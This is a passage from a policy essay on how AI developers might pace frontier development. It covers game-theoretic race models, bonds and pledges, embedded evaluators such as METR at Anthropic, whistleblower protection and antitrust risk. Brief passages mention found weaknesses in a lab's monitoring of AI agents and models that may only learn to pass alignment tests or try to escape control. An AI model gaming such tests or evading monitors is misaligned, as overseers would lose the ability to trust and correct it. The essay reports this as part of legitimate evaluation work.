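The tariff makes joining clearly better for the United States, which would otherwise do better to let others cut emissions. None of the model's 15 regions joins without a tariff, but at a carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff is enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation.

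The tariff is more credible than a threat to abandon the pact for two reasons. It threatens countries' trade, which they value whatever happens to the climate. Small tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, whereas a developer that resumes racing to punish an outsider endangers itself too. However, Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with their own tariffs, and he proposes changing international trade law to forbid such retaliation.

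A club's requirements, like a treaty's, can be too strict. With a target carbon price of $100, many countries would rather pay the tariff than join. Because so few join, staying outside costs less, and at medium tariffs the global average carbon price ends up lower than with a $50 target.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate that a climate club could achieve between 33 and 68 percent of the best possible cut in emissions, depending on whether the European Union founds it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. They estimate that taxing imports only for the carbon in them would achieve just 3.4 percent of what ideal policies could. For AI, this suggests that shutting an outsider's riskiest model out of a market would put much less pressure on the outsider than shutting out all its products.

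An alliance of AI developers could offer its members safety research, computing power or access to customers, but none of these works quite like a tariff. Safety research is easy to share, but withholding it would leave outsiders with more dangerous systems, and members would suffer from any resulting disaster. Access to the research also attracts only developers that already want to be safer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that some developers should pay for shared safety research even if others take advantage of it, which means the alliance could no longer use it as a reward for joining.

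Every developer wants computing power, but extra chips could help members speed up, so the alliance would need to control how members used them. Access to customers is the closest equivalent to Nordhaus's tariff. For example, a government could buy only from members or allow only their products into its market. Developers could not easily arrange this themselves, and a company that sells mainly in other countries would lose little by staying out.

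*Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (Dollinger, 2024) examines when the threat of exclusion is strong enough to hold an alliance together. In its model, contestants can form alliances and also share technology that makes their efforts easier. Without shared technology, no alliance is stable. If everyone shares it and a contestant that leaves the alliance also loses the technology, an alliance of all contestants can last, but only if each would keep making an effort. A contestant that planned to make no effort and rely on its allies' work would have no use for the technology, so the threat of losing it would not keep that contestant in the alliance. Similarly, a promise of shared computing power would do little to keep a company in an AI alliance if it already had all the chips it could use.

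### Chinese developers and the American lead

The most important outsiders to a pact among American companies are Chinese developers. In July 2026, AI employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, besides the fear of slowing down alone, there was a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. The employees wanted an international effort for that reason, and some experts proposed a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with limits and verification on both sides.

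One reply is that the Americans are ahead, so they can slow down without falling behind. Whether this is right depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose an American alliance is six months ahead and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the alliance delays a single release by two months and then returns to full speed, it remains four months ahead. If it instead drops to half speed indefinitely, the Chinese developers gain half a month every month and draw level after a year. An alliance that slows down permanently can therefore keep its lead only if its followers slow down too.

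Opponents of a slowdown are therefore right that a lasting one could use up the lead, but not every delay would. Their stronger argument is that the alliance might overestimate its lead and find out too late, because nobody outside a company can see its unreleased models. A narrow lead can also tempt the follower to race past a leader that pauses, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

Supporters can answer that if the leaders slowed down, the followers would slow down somewhat too. Some of the followers' progress comes from copying the leaders' methods or training on the answers of the leaders' models (distillation), and there would be less to copy. This would reduce leakage, but the effect would shrink as the followers caught up and made more discoveries of their own.

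American chip rules also affect the followers' speed. A November 2026 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to access chips they could not import. According to unnamed sources in a *Business Times* report that month, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

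If chip shortages held Chinese developers to three-quarters speed in the example, an alliance at half speed would stay ahead for two years instead of one, and an alliance at three-quarters speed would keep its lead. But the chip rule gives Chinese companies no reason to join a pact, because it restricts computing power according to who is using it, however careful they are. Nordhaus's tariff, by contrast, no longer applies to a country once it joins the club. In the role-play games, cutting off chips slowed development but didn't stop it, and it increased mistrust. The United States could try to make membership attractive by offering to relax the restrictions in return for verified restraint, but if verification failed, the extra chips would help China catch up.

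In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) describes the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control. Both aims are compatible with racing at full speed, so American developers considering a pact at the end of 2026 had to assume that their Chinese competitors would be outside it.

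An agreement between the two countries might need to cover what happens to the loser as well as the speed of the race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that each side must be guaranteed its independence and form of government if the other finishes first. This would make losing less frightening, and in the two-developer example a better payoff for the loser can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. They admit that the guarantee would be hard to enforce, since the winner might be strong enough to break it.

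### Open-weight models and smaller firms

A developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. Developers cannot take back a model they have published. An alliance can therefore delay a dangerous ability only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it.

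Open-weight models also weaken the benefits of membership. A company that starts from a free model needs less help from the alliance, and someone who downloads a model anonymously has no market access to lose. The alliance would have more influence over the few companies able to train such models, because they need many chips and often sell other services. It would also have to decide whether members could publish their models' weights, since that would share their progress with every outsider.

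Restraint by smaller firms adds little safety while they are far behind, and the cost of testing and inspections would burden them more than large companies. Some may also see the alliance as a cartel that protects the leaders. Nordhaus faced a similar problem with poor countries and suggested letting them stay out until their income passed a threshold. An AI alliance could exempt a developer until its computing power or its models' abilities reached a certain level.

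Such a threshold would have to be low enough to catch newcomers before they became dangerous. Intelligence Rising had teams for large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and its designers later acknowledged that start-ups had built many of the best systems. A firm that looks too small to matter when the leaders sign a pact may be one of their main competitors a few years later, and it would have good reason to stay just below the threshold until it was ready to overtake them.

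## Inspection and penalties for broken pledges

An alliance must also deal with members that join and then race in secret. In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma, with disaster risks of 0.2 and 0.4, racing adds 2.2 to a developer's payoff whatever its rival does. A promise of restraint becomes a commitment when the expected penalty for breaking it is at least 2.2. That requires someone who can detect a breach and someone who can impose the penalty.

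### How large the penalty must be

Suppose each developer deposits a bond with a third party and forfeits the bond if inspectors catch it racing. With a prize of 10, the pledge holds if the chance of detection multiplied by the bond is at least 2.2. The bond must therefore be at least 4.4 if the chance of detection is 50 percent, 10 (the whole prize) if it is 22 percent, and 22 (more than twice the prize) if it is 10 percent.

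If the prize were $1 trillion, a bond of 4.4 would mean setting aside $440 billion. Frequent inspection allows a smaller bond, because a developer that cheats has less time to build a lead before it is caught. Suppose inspectors check ten times per generation of models, with a 50 percent chance of detection each time, and a developer that races gains 0.22 between checks. A bond of 0.44, or $44 billion, is then enough. This works only if a developer has to stop racing once caught, and if racing briefly brings only a small part of the gain. If a few weeks could decide the race, the bond would have to be larger.

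Mistaken accusations also increase the bond needed to deter racing. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer 10 percent of the time, racing raises the chance of losing the bond by only 40 percentage points, so the bond must be 5.5. An honest developer then loses 0.55 on average and keeps 4.45, which is more than the 3 it would get from a race. If inspectors wrongly accused honest developers 40 percent of the time, the bond would have to be 22. Honest developers would then lose 8.8 on average, which would leave them worse off than in a race, so none would sign.

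A fine collected after the race is a weaker deterrent than a bond, because a developer that has lost the race or suffered a disaster has nothing to pay it with. If the fine equals the whole prize and the chance of detection is 50 percent, it halves the expected payoff from racing. A developer that races alone wins without a disaster 72 percent of the time, so its payoff falls from 7.2 to 3.6, less than the 5 it would get by holding back. When both race, each wins without a disaster only 30 percent of the time, so each one's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.8 from holding back. The fine therefore turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which it deters a developer that expects its rival to hold back but not one that expects its rival to race, whereas a large enough bond deters both.

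### Rules that punish all risk-taking

These calculations assume that both developers are better off if both hold back. A regulator may not know whether that is true, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows how a penalty can then do harm.

In their model, two developers race to complete W steps. In every round they share a market income b in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize B. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c each round. An unsafe one avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability r it suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A developer that is unsafe half the time faces half the risk. Someone may also discover the unsafe work in any round, and the developer then earns no market income that round. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with human players used the same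 payoffs per round.

In this evolutionary model, a population of 100 developers meet in pairs. Each tends to copy others that have done better than itself, rather than work out a best reply. Some always develop safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. The model predicts how much of the time each strategy prevails.

In an early race, the prize is close enough to outweigh market income. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 steps, it is worth 100 per round, against a market income of 4. Ignoring the market, two safe developers get 50 each per round and two unsafe ones get 50s(1 − r) each. Safe development is therefore better for both if r is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 100s(1 − r) per round, and leaves its rival with nothing. Safe development spreads only if it pays more on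 average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 50 to exceed 150s(1 − r), so r must be above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent:

| Risk of disaster | Better for both developers | What spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
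| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

A penalty helps only in the dilemma zone. In the innovation zone, an effective penalty makes developers give up risks that would have benefited them all. When more than two developers compete, the dilemma zone extends to higher levels of risk, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

Neither threshold depends on the chance of being found out. Losing 4 matters little to a developer racing for 100 per round, and Han and colleagues find the same result even if the developer loses its market income in every later round. As with the bond, a penalty has to be large compared with the prize, so temporarily suspending a product would do little to deter a company that expected to win the whole market.

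In a late race, the prize is so distant that market income determines what developers do. With b = 4 and c = 1, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, and two unsafe ones each earn 2(1 − r) if no one monitors them. Unsafe development is better for both at any risk r below 50 percent. Safe development still spreads in part of that range, so the dilemma is reversed, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking and monitor less.

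That conclusion depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic model, only the developer that took the risk does, and in a variation the developers share the loss. Neither version includes any loss to the public, so a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as innovation. If a disaster also cost the public ten times the prize, the upper limit of the innovation zone in an early race would fall from 33 to 3 percent. The warning about over-regulation therefore suits ordinary software better than systems that might cause a catastrophe. But a regulator still cannot tell which zone a race is in unless it can measure the risk.

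### Penalties only for those who pledge

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a way round this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before racing, each of two developers can offer to develop safely in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and those who make it lose a little of their payoff each round for giving up their other options. A developer that refuses can race without penalty. If one pledges and then races anyway, its rival can slow it down, but this also slows the rival. In another version, an outside institution imposes the penalty and the rival loses no speed.

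The population contains five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to pledge? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest racer | No | Always develops unsafely |
| False pledger | Yes | Always develops unsafely |
| Trusting pledger | Yes | Develops safely if the pledge takes effect, otherwise unsafely; never punishes |
| Punishing pledger | Yes | Does the same, but punishes a rival that breaks the pledge |
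| Unconditionally safe | No | Always develops safely |

This example assumes a risk of 60 percent and a speed of 1.5, which is in the dilemma zone, and leaves out market income and the small cost of pledging. Two punishing pledgers get 50 each per round, while two honest racers get 30 each. If a pledger meets an honest racer, no pledge takes effect, so the pledger races too and both get 30. A pledger therefore never does worse than the honest racer it meets, and it does better when it meets another pledger. An unconditionally safe developer, by contrast, gets nothing against a racer, who gets 60.

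This makes pledging more successful than honest racing whenever the risk is above 1 − 1/s, which is exactly when safe development is better for both developers. At a risk of 20 percent, two honest racers get 60 each, so honest racing spreads and nobody punishes it. The regulator does not need to know the risk, because the developers' willingness to pledge depends on it.

The remaining danger is the false pledger, who gets 60 instead of 50 by cheating a trusting one. In the main examples, punishment cuts the false pledger's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, the punisher still moves faster than the false pledger. If it slows the punisher from 1 to 0, the false pledger stays ahead. In the simulations, some false pledgers survive when punishing slows the punisher this much.

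Han and colleagues compare pledges with a rule that allows developers to punish anyone who develops unsafely. Effective punishment that places little burden on the punisher suppresses risk-taking across much of the innovation zone, while punishment that places a heavy burden on the punisher leaves a lot of unsafe development in the dilemma zone. Pledges do better in both cases. At a risk of 60 percent, they reduce unsafe development for most combinations of punishment strength and burden on the punisher. At 75 or 90 percent, safe development prevails under either system. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing, though a weaker penalty makes development in the dilemma zone less safe.

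This model leaves out the problem of detection by assuming that developers can always see when a rival has broken its pledge. The pledge also covers only two developers, and Han and colleagues leave larger groups for later work. Letting developers who refuse the pledge race freely makes sense only if they alone bear the risk. If a disaster would harm everyone, a developer that honestly but wrongly puts the risk at 20 percent can refuse the pledge, and its more worried rival will then race too. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the pledges with legal contracts, although antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree to.

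### What each instrument can detect

Real developers have several ways to make a pledge more credible, but few of these provide both information and a penalty.

| Instrument | What it reveals | What it misses | Who can impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal decisions and staff opinions as they develop | Projects the company hides from them | Nobody, unless a law or contract provides for it |
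| Outside audits | Documents, tests and models that the company supplies | What happens between audits or outside their scope | Customers, insurers or regulators that act on the results |
| Compute monitoring | How many chips are running, where and for how long | What they are computing | Chip suppliers, data-centre operators and governments |
| Posted bonds | Nothing | Every breach that no inspector reports | Whoever holds the money |
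| Conditional pledges | Nothing | Every breach that other developers do not see | The other developers, by racing again |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden projects and the reasons for them | Secrets that very few people know | Courts and regulators |

Compute monitoring relies on frontier models needing a very large number of chips and a great deal of electricity to train. A data centre operator can measure how heavily a tenant uses the chips without reading the tenant's code. A company that owns its data centres would have to let someone else measure this. But companies use the same chips for safety research, capability research and customer work, so heavy use does not prove that a company is racing. Better training methods can also let a developer do more within a limit on computing power. If they triple the effective training a developer gets from each chip every year, a fixed limit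 allows nine times as much after two years.

Compute monitoring has the advantage that some of those who can detect a breach can also punish it. An operator that cuts off the chips of a developer that broke its pledge slows that developer directly, much as the penalty does in the pledge model. But the operator would lose a large customer, and some operators also develop AI themselves.

Enforcing a bond requires a judge as well as an inspector. If the forfeited money went to the other developers or to the inspectors, they would gain by making false accusations. Giving it to someone with no say in the verdict would be safer. The pact would also have to define racing precisely enough for the judge to decide whether it had happened, and "taking adequate time for safety" would be too vague.

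Conditional pledges solve a different problem. A developer that promises to hold back only if its rival does is less likely to be left with 0.8 while the rival races. But if two developers make this promise to each other and both race, neither has broken it. They need a date on which both start holding back, or one of them has to go first, and in the prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty.

Combining a conditional pledge with bonds solves both problems. Suppose the bonds bind only if both developers post them. A developer that refuses can expect a race and a payoff of 3, while one that signs can expect 5, so both should sign. The punishing pledgers follow the same logic, but use speed where the bonds use money. As with any alliance, this arrangement becomes harder with more developers.

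Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all taken part in an outside audit by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. The audit assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In May 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and wording of a survey on how people used the model.

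Such reviews show that an auditor can publicly disagree with a company. But they check the company's arguments about risk, and a pact would also need someone to check how fast the company develops AI. Reviewing a document also cannot reveal a training run that the company left out of it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, without waiting for other companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate.

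Evaluators had previously seen much less. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one Anthropic employee. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from the company's internal report alone. The terms of the review, which predated the new arrangement, allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither.

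The first partner Anthropic announced after the September commitment was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. According to the announcement, there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

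METR's team followed on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in them.

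The results published on November 5 give some idea of how useful this access is. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

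In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rivals in a pact would want to know about this kind of disagreement, and they could not have learned of it from the public report.

They would also want to see the evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

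That explanation is reasonable, but it points to a lasting difficulty for any pact, because the evidence that would show rivals how fast a company is moving may also help them move faster. An evaluator can avoid this by examining the evidence and reporting only a verdict, much as Ding's confidential channel keeps a safety warning from speeding up a competitor. The rivals then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

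An evaluator that works for several competitors must also keep their secrets from one another. METR tests both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. In a three-week exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits leaks, but it also means fewer colleagues can check their conclusions. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but its access to several frontier developers will keep it an attractive target.

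### Whether the evaluators are independent

SE Gyges made the harshest case against the arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published within days of Amodei's essay. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

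Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR fits these criteria better than Accenture does. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies give it free access to their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating without Anthropic's goodwill. Accenture is making a large joint investment with Anthropic and earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

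The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank supervisor works for a government that can fine or close the bank, whereas METR can only publish. In the bond calculation, embedding raises the chance of detection but does not create a penalty. Any penalty has to come from customers, investors, employees or rivals who read the reports, and nobody knows whether it would come close to the gain from racing.

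Anthropic could also end the arrangement, but others would notice. If it expelled METR's team shortly after promising continuing access, its rivals would have good reason to suspect that it was hiding something, just as partners suspect a member of an alliance that stops publishing its safety scores. The prospect of suspicion deters a company only if its rivals would respond, and it doesn't stop a company from keeping its evaluators while steering them away from a secret project. Six evaluators may not notice such a project, particularly if few employees know of it.

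In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers outside evaluation valuable but is concerned that evaluators have nothing definite to check. She thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standard safety claims that could be shown to be true or false, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass the test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods.

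This objection applies more to promises about safety than to promises about speed. An evaluator with access to a company's records could check whether it had kept a training run below an agreed size, or waited 60 days before using a new model in its research, without having to determine how dangerous the model was. Pacing pledges about such actions would be less closely tied to the danger, but they would be easier to verify, and a judge could decide whether a company had broken them.

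Embedding evaluators in one company also shows rivals only what that company is doing. That could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma every developer would need to be inspected and face a penalty for breaking its pledge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would allow a government to impose the penalty. Companies that signed the White House accord in September had already pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that pledge was voluntary. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators and protect their independence.

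### Employees who report a breach

A company can hide a project from six visitors more easily than from its own employees. Suppose 20 employees know about a secret training run, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. There is then a 64 percent chance that at least one reports it, and a bond of 3.4 is enough to deter the company. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance to 1 percent, the chance of a report drops to 18 percent, and the bond would have to be 12.1, more than the whole prize. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore deter violations of a pact as effectively as a much larger penalty.

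California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, bars developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to investigate it. Breaking a private agreement on the pace of development would not necessarily count as such a danger. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is also not one of the authorities, so an employee who told it about a breach might have less protection than one who told the state's attorney general.

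Some employees talk to outside evaluators openly as part of their job, but it can be unclear what they may share. The company still has secrets to protect, and an employee could share too much by accident. Employees who think they could be dismissed over a conversation with an evaluator will say less, even if the company would only dismiss someone for good reason. A developer could reduce this fear by agreeing with its evaluators in advance on what staff may tell them, and by letting someone outside the company decide whether an employee has shared too much.

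## Antitrust law and the line between safety pact and cartel

Common limits, inspectors and bonds make a pact more reliable, but they also make it look more like a cartel. In both, rivals agree to supply less than they would if they were competing. An alliance of AI developers would do this by releasing weaker models or releasing the same ones later, much as a sugar cartel sells less sugar.

A court cannot always tell a safety pact from a cartel by reading the agreement. In the two-developer example, joint restraint benefits both developers because it avoids a disaster. If there were no danger, and racing just cost each developer 1 in extra chips and salaries, two racers would expect 4 each (half of the prize of 10, minus that cost), while two developers that agreed to hold back would expect 5 each. They would gain by signing the same pact, but their customers would get slower progress with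 nothing in return.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can bring civil cases against competitors that make such agreements, as can state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, and those who win can collect treble damages (three times what they lost).

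The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that a developer that decides alone to slow down is unlikely to violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it has agreed with nobody. But an informal understanding counts as an agreement even without a contract, and plaintiffs can try to prove one from circumstantial evidence, including what executives say in public.

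Similar behaviour alone does not prove that companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the case because the customers had shown only that the companies behaved alike, which each might have done for its own reasons.

Developers that maintained restraint just by watching each other, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would probably break no law. But they may need to talk to move from racing to restraint, and antitrust law makes such talks risky.

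### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has shown that an agreement exists, the court decides how closely to examine it. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

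An agreement to stop developing and releasing models restricts output on its face. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits automatically. That case concerned a limit on how many college football games could be televised. The Court did consider the colleges' reasons, because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the limit. Developers could argue that they also need some joint rules, though they already sell AI models without them.

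Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

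Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more charitably, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a slowdown that protects those people doesn't benefit competition, however many lives it saves, and this weakens the argument. A common safety test can help competition by showing buyers which model is safer.

Other lawyers partly support this reading. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on coordinated slowdowns. One agreed that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is also more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers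 have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead also expects most safety collaborations to survive a challenge, and his warning is mainly about the pause.

### From incident reports to joint limits

The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. This table draws on Felstead's analysis, with the least risky forms first.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase it |
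|---|---|---|
| Obeying limits set by law | None under section 1 | Agreeing privately to go beyond the law |
| Sharing safety research and incident reports | Low | Including prices, release dates or customer data |
| Testing one another's models | Low | Access to unreleased models, which can reveal a rival's plans |
| Setting common test standards | Low to moderate | Using the standard to exclude rivals or delay products |
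| Hiring the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Substantial, but open to argument | Leaving the auditor discretion over when to stop everyone |
| Agreeing to limit training or delay releases | High, possibly illegal per se | Little outside evidence that the limit is about safety |
| Dividing up customers, or setting minimum prices to pay for safety work | Illegal per se | – |

Developers already collaborate in some of the ways that carry less antitrust risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Tests run after a model's release come too late to affect the decision to release it.

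The auditor in the table comes from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause certain work if its own model or another developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities. Separate contracts make the scheme easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. But one developer's failed test would still make its competitors pause, so a court might see the scheme as a joint restriction of output.

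A well-meant safety promise can unintentionally lead to a cartel. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that gets close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the rival's consent to start assisting. The two companies would then have an agreement that, among other effects, removes a competitor.

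Felstead's main point about pauses is that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding is safer in court but, as the earlier examples show, much less likely to hold.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Newsday's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money.

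The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked e-mails or meeting minutes. Their main evidence starts with Amodei's essay of 12 September, which they treat as an offer, and the endorsements by OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, which they treat as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

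The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They argue that Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption shows the companies meant to go ahead anyway. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly what the law allows.

The plaintiffs object to private companies making the decision themselves. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. US law generally protects competitors that lobby together, even for rules that would restrict competition.

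The suit differs from *Twombly* because the executives responded to a specific proposal, whereas the phone companies had merely behaved alike. But the plaintiffs still have to show that praising an essay committed the executives to something, and none of the endorsements they cite set a speed, a date or a penalty. They must also show that subscribers received less, which is hard while the companies keep releasing new models. The endorsements were cheap talk in the game-theoretic sense, but even a promise too weak to change a rival's behavior can attract a lawsuit.

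The plaintiffs seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on their claims.

### Guidance and letters

The agencies could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for Congress. In 2000 they issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" where they would normally presume an arrangement lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered research that at least three other independent efforts could replace. An alliance of most of the frontier developers would fall outside both zones.

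The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024, over the objection of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. By July 2026 they were working on a new version, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies could use it to explain when they would weigh the merits of a pause rather than condemn it automatically. But new guidelines would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could change them.

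Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department then says that it does not currently intend to sue or that it will sue, or it declines to answer. Even after a favourable answer, it can still sue later. In 2025 Felstead suggested that developers might not have tried this because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain than before and might invite an investigation.

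### What Congress could protect

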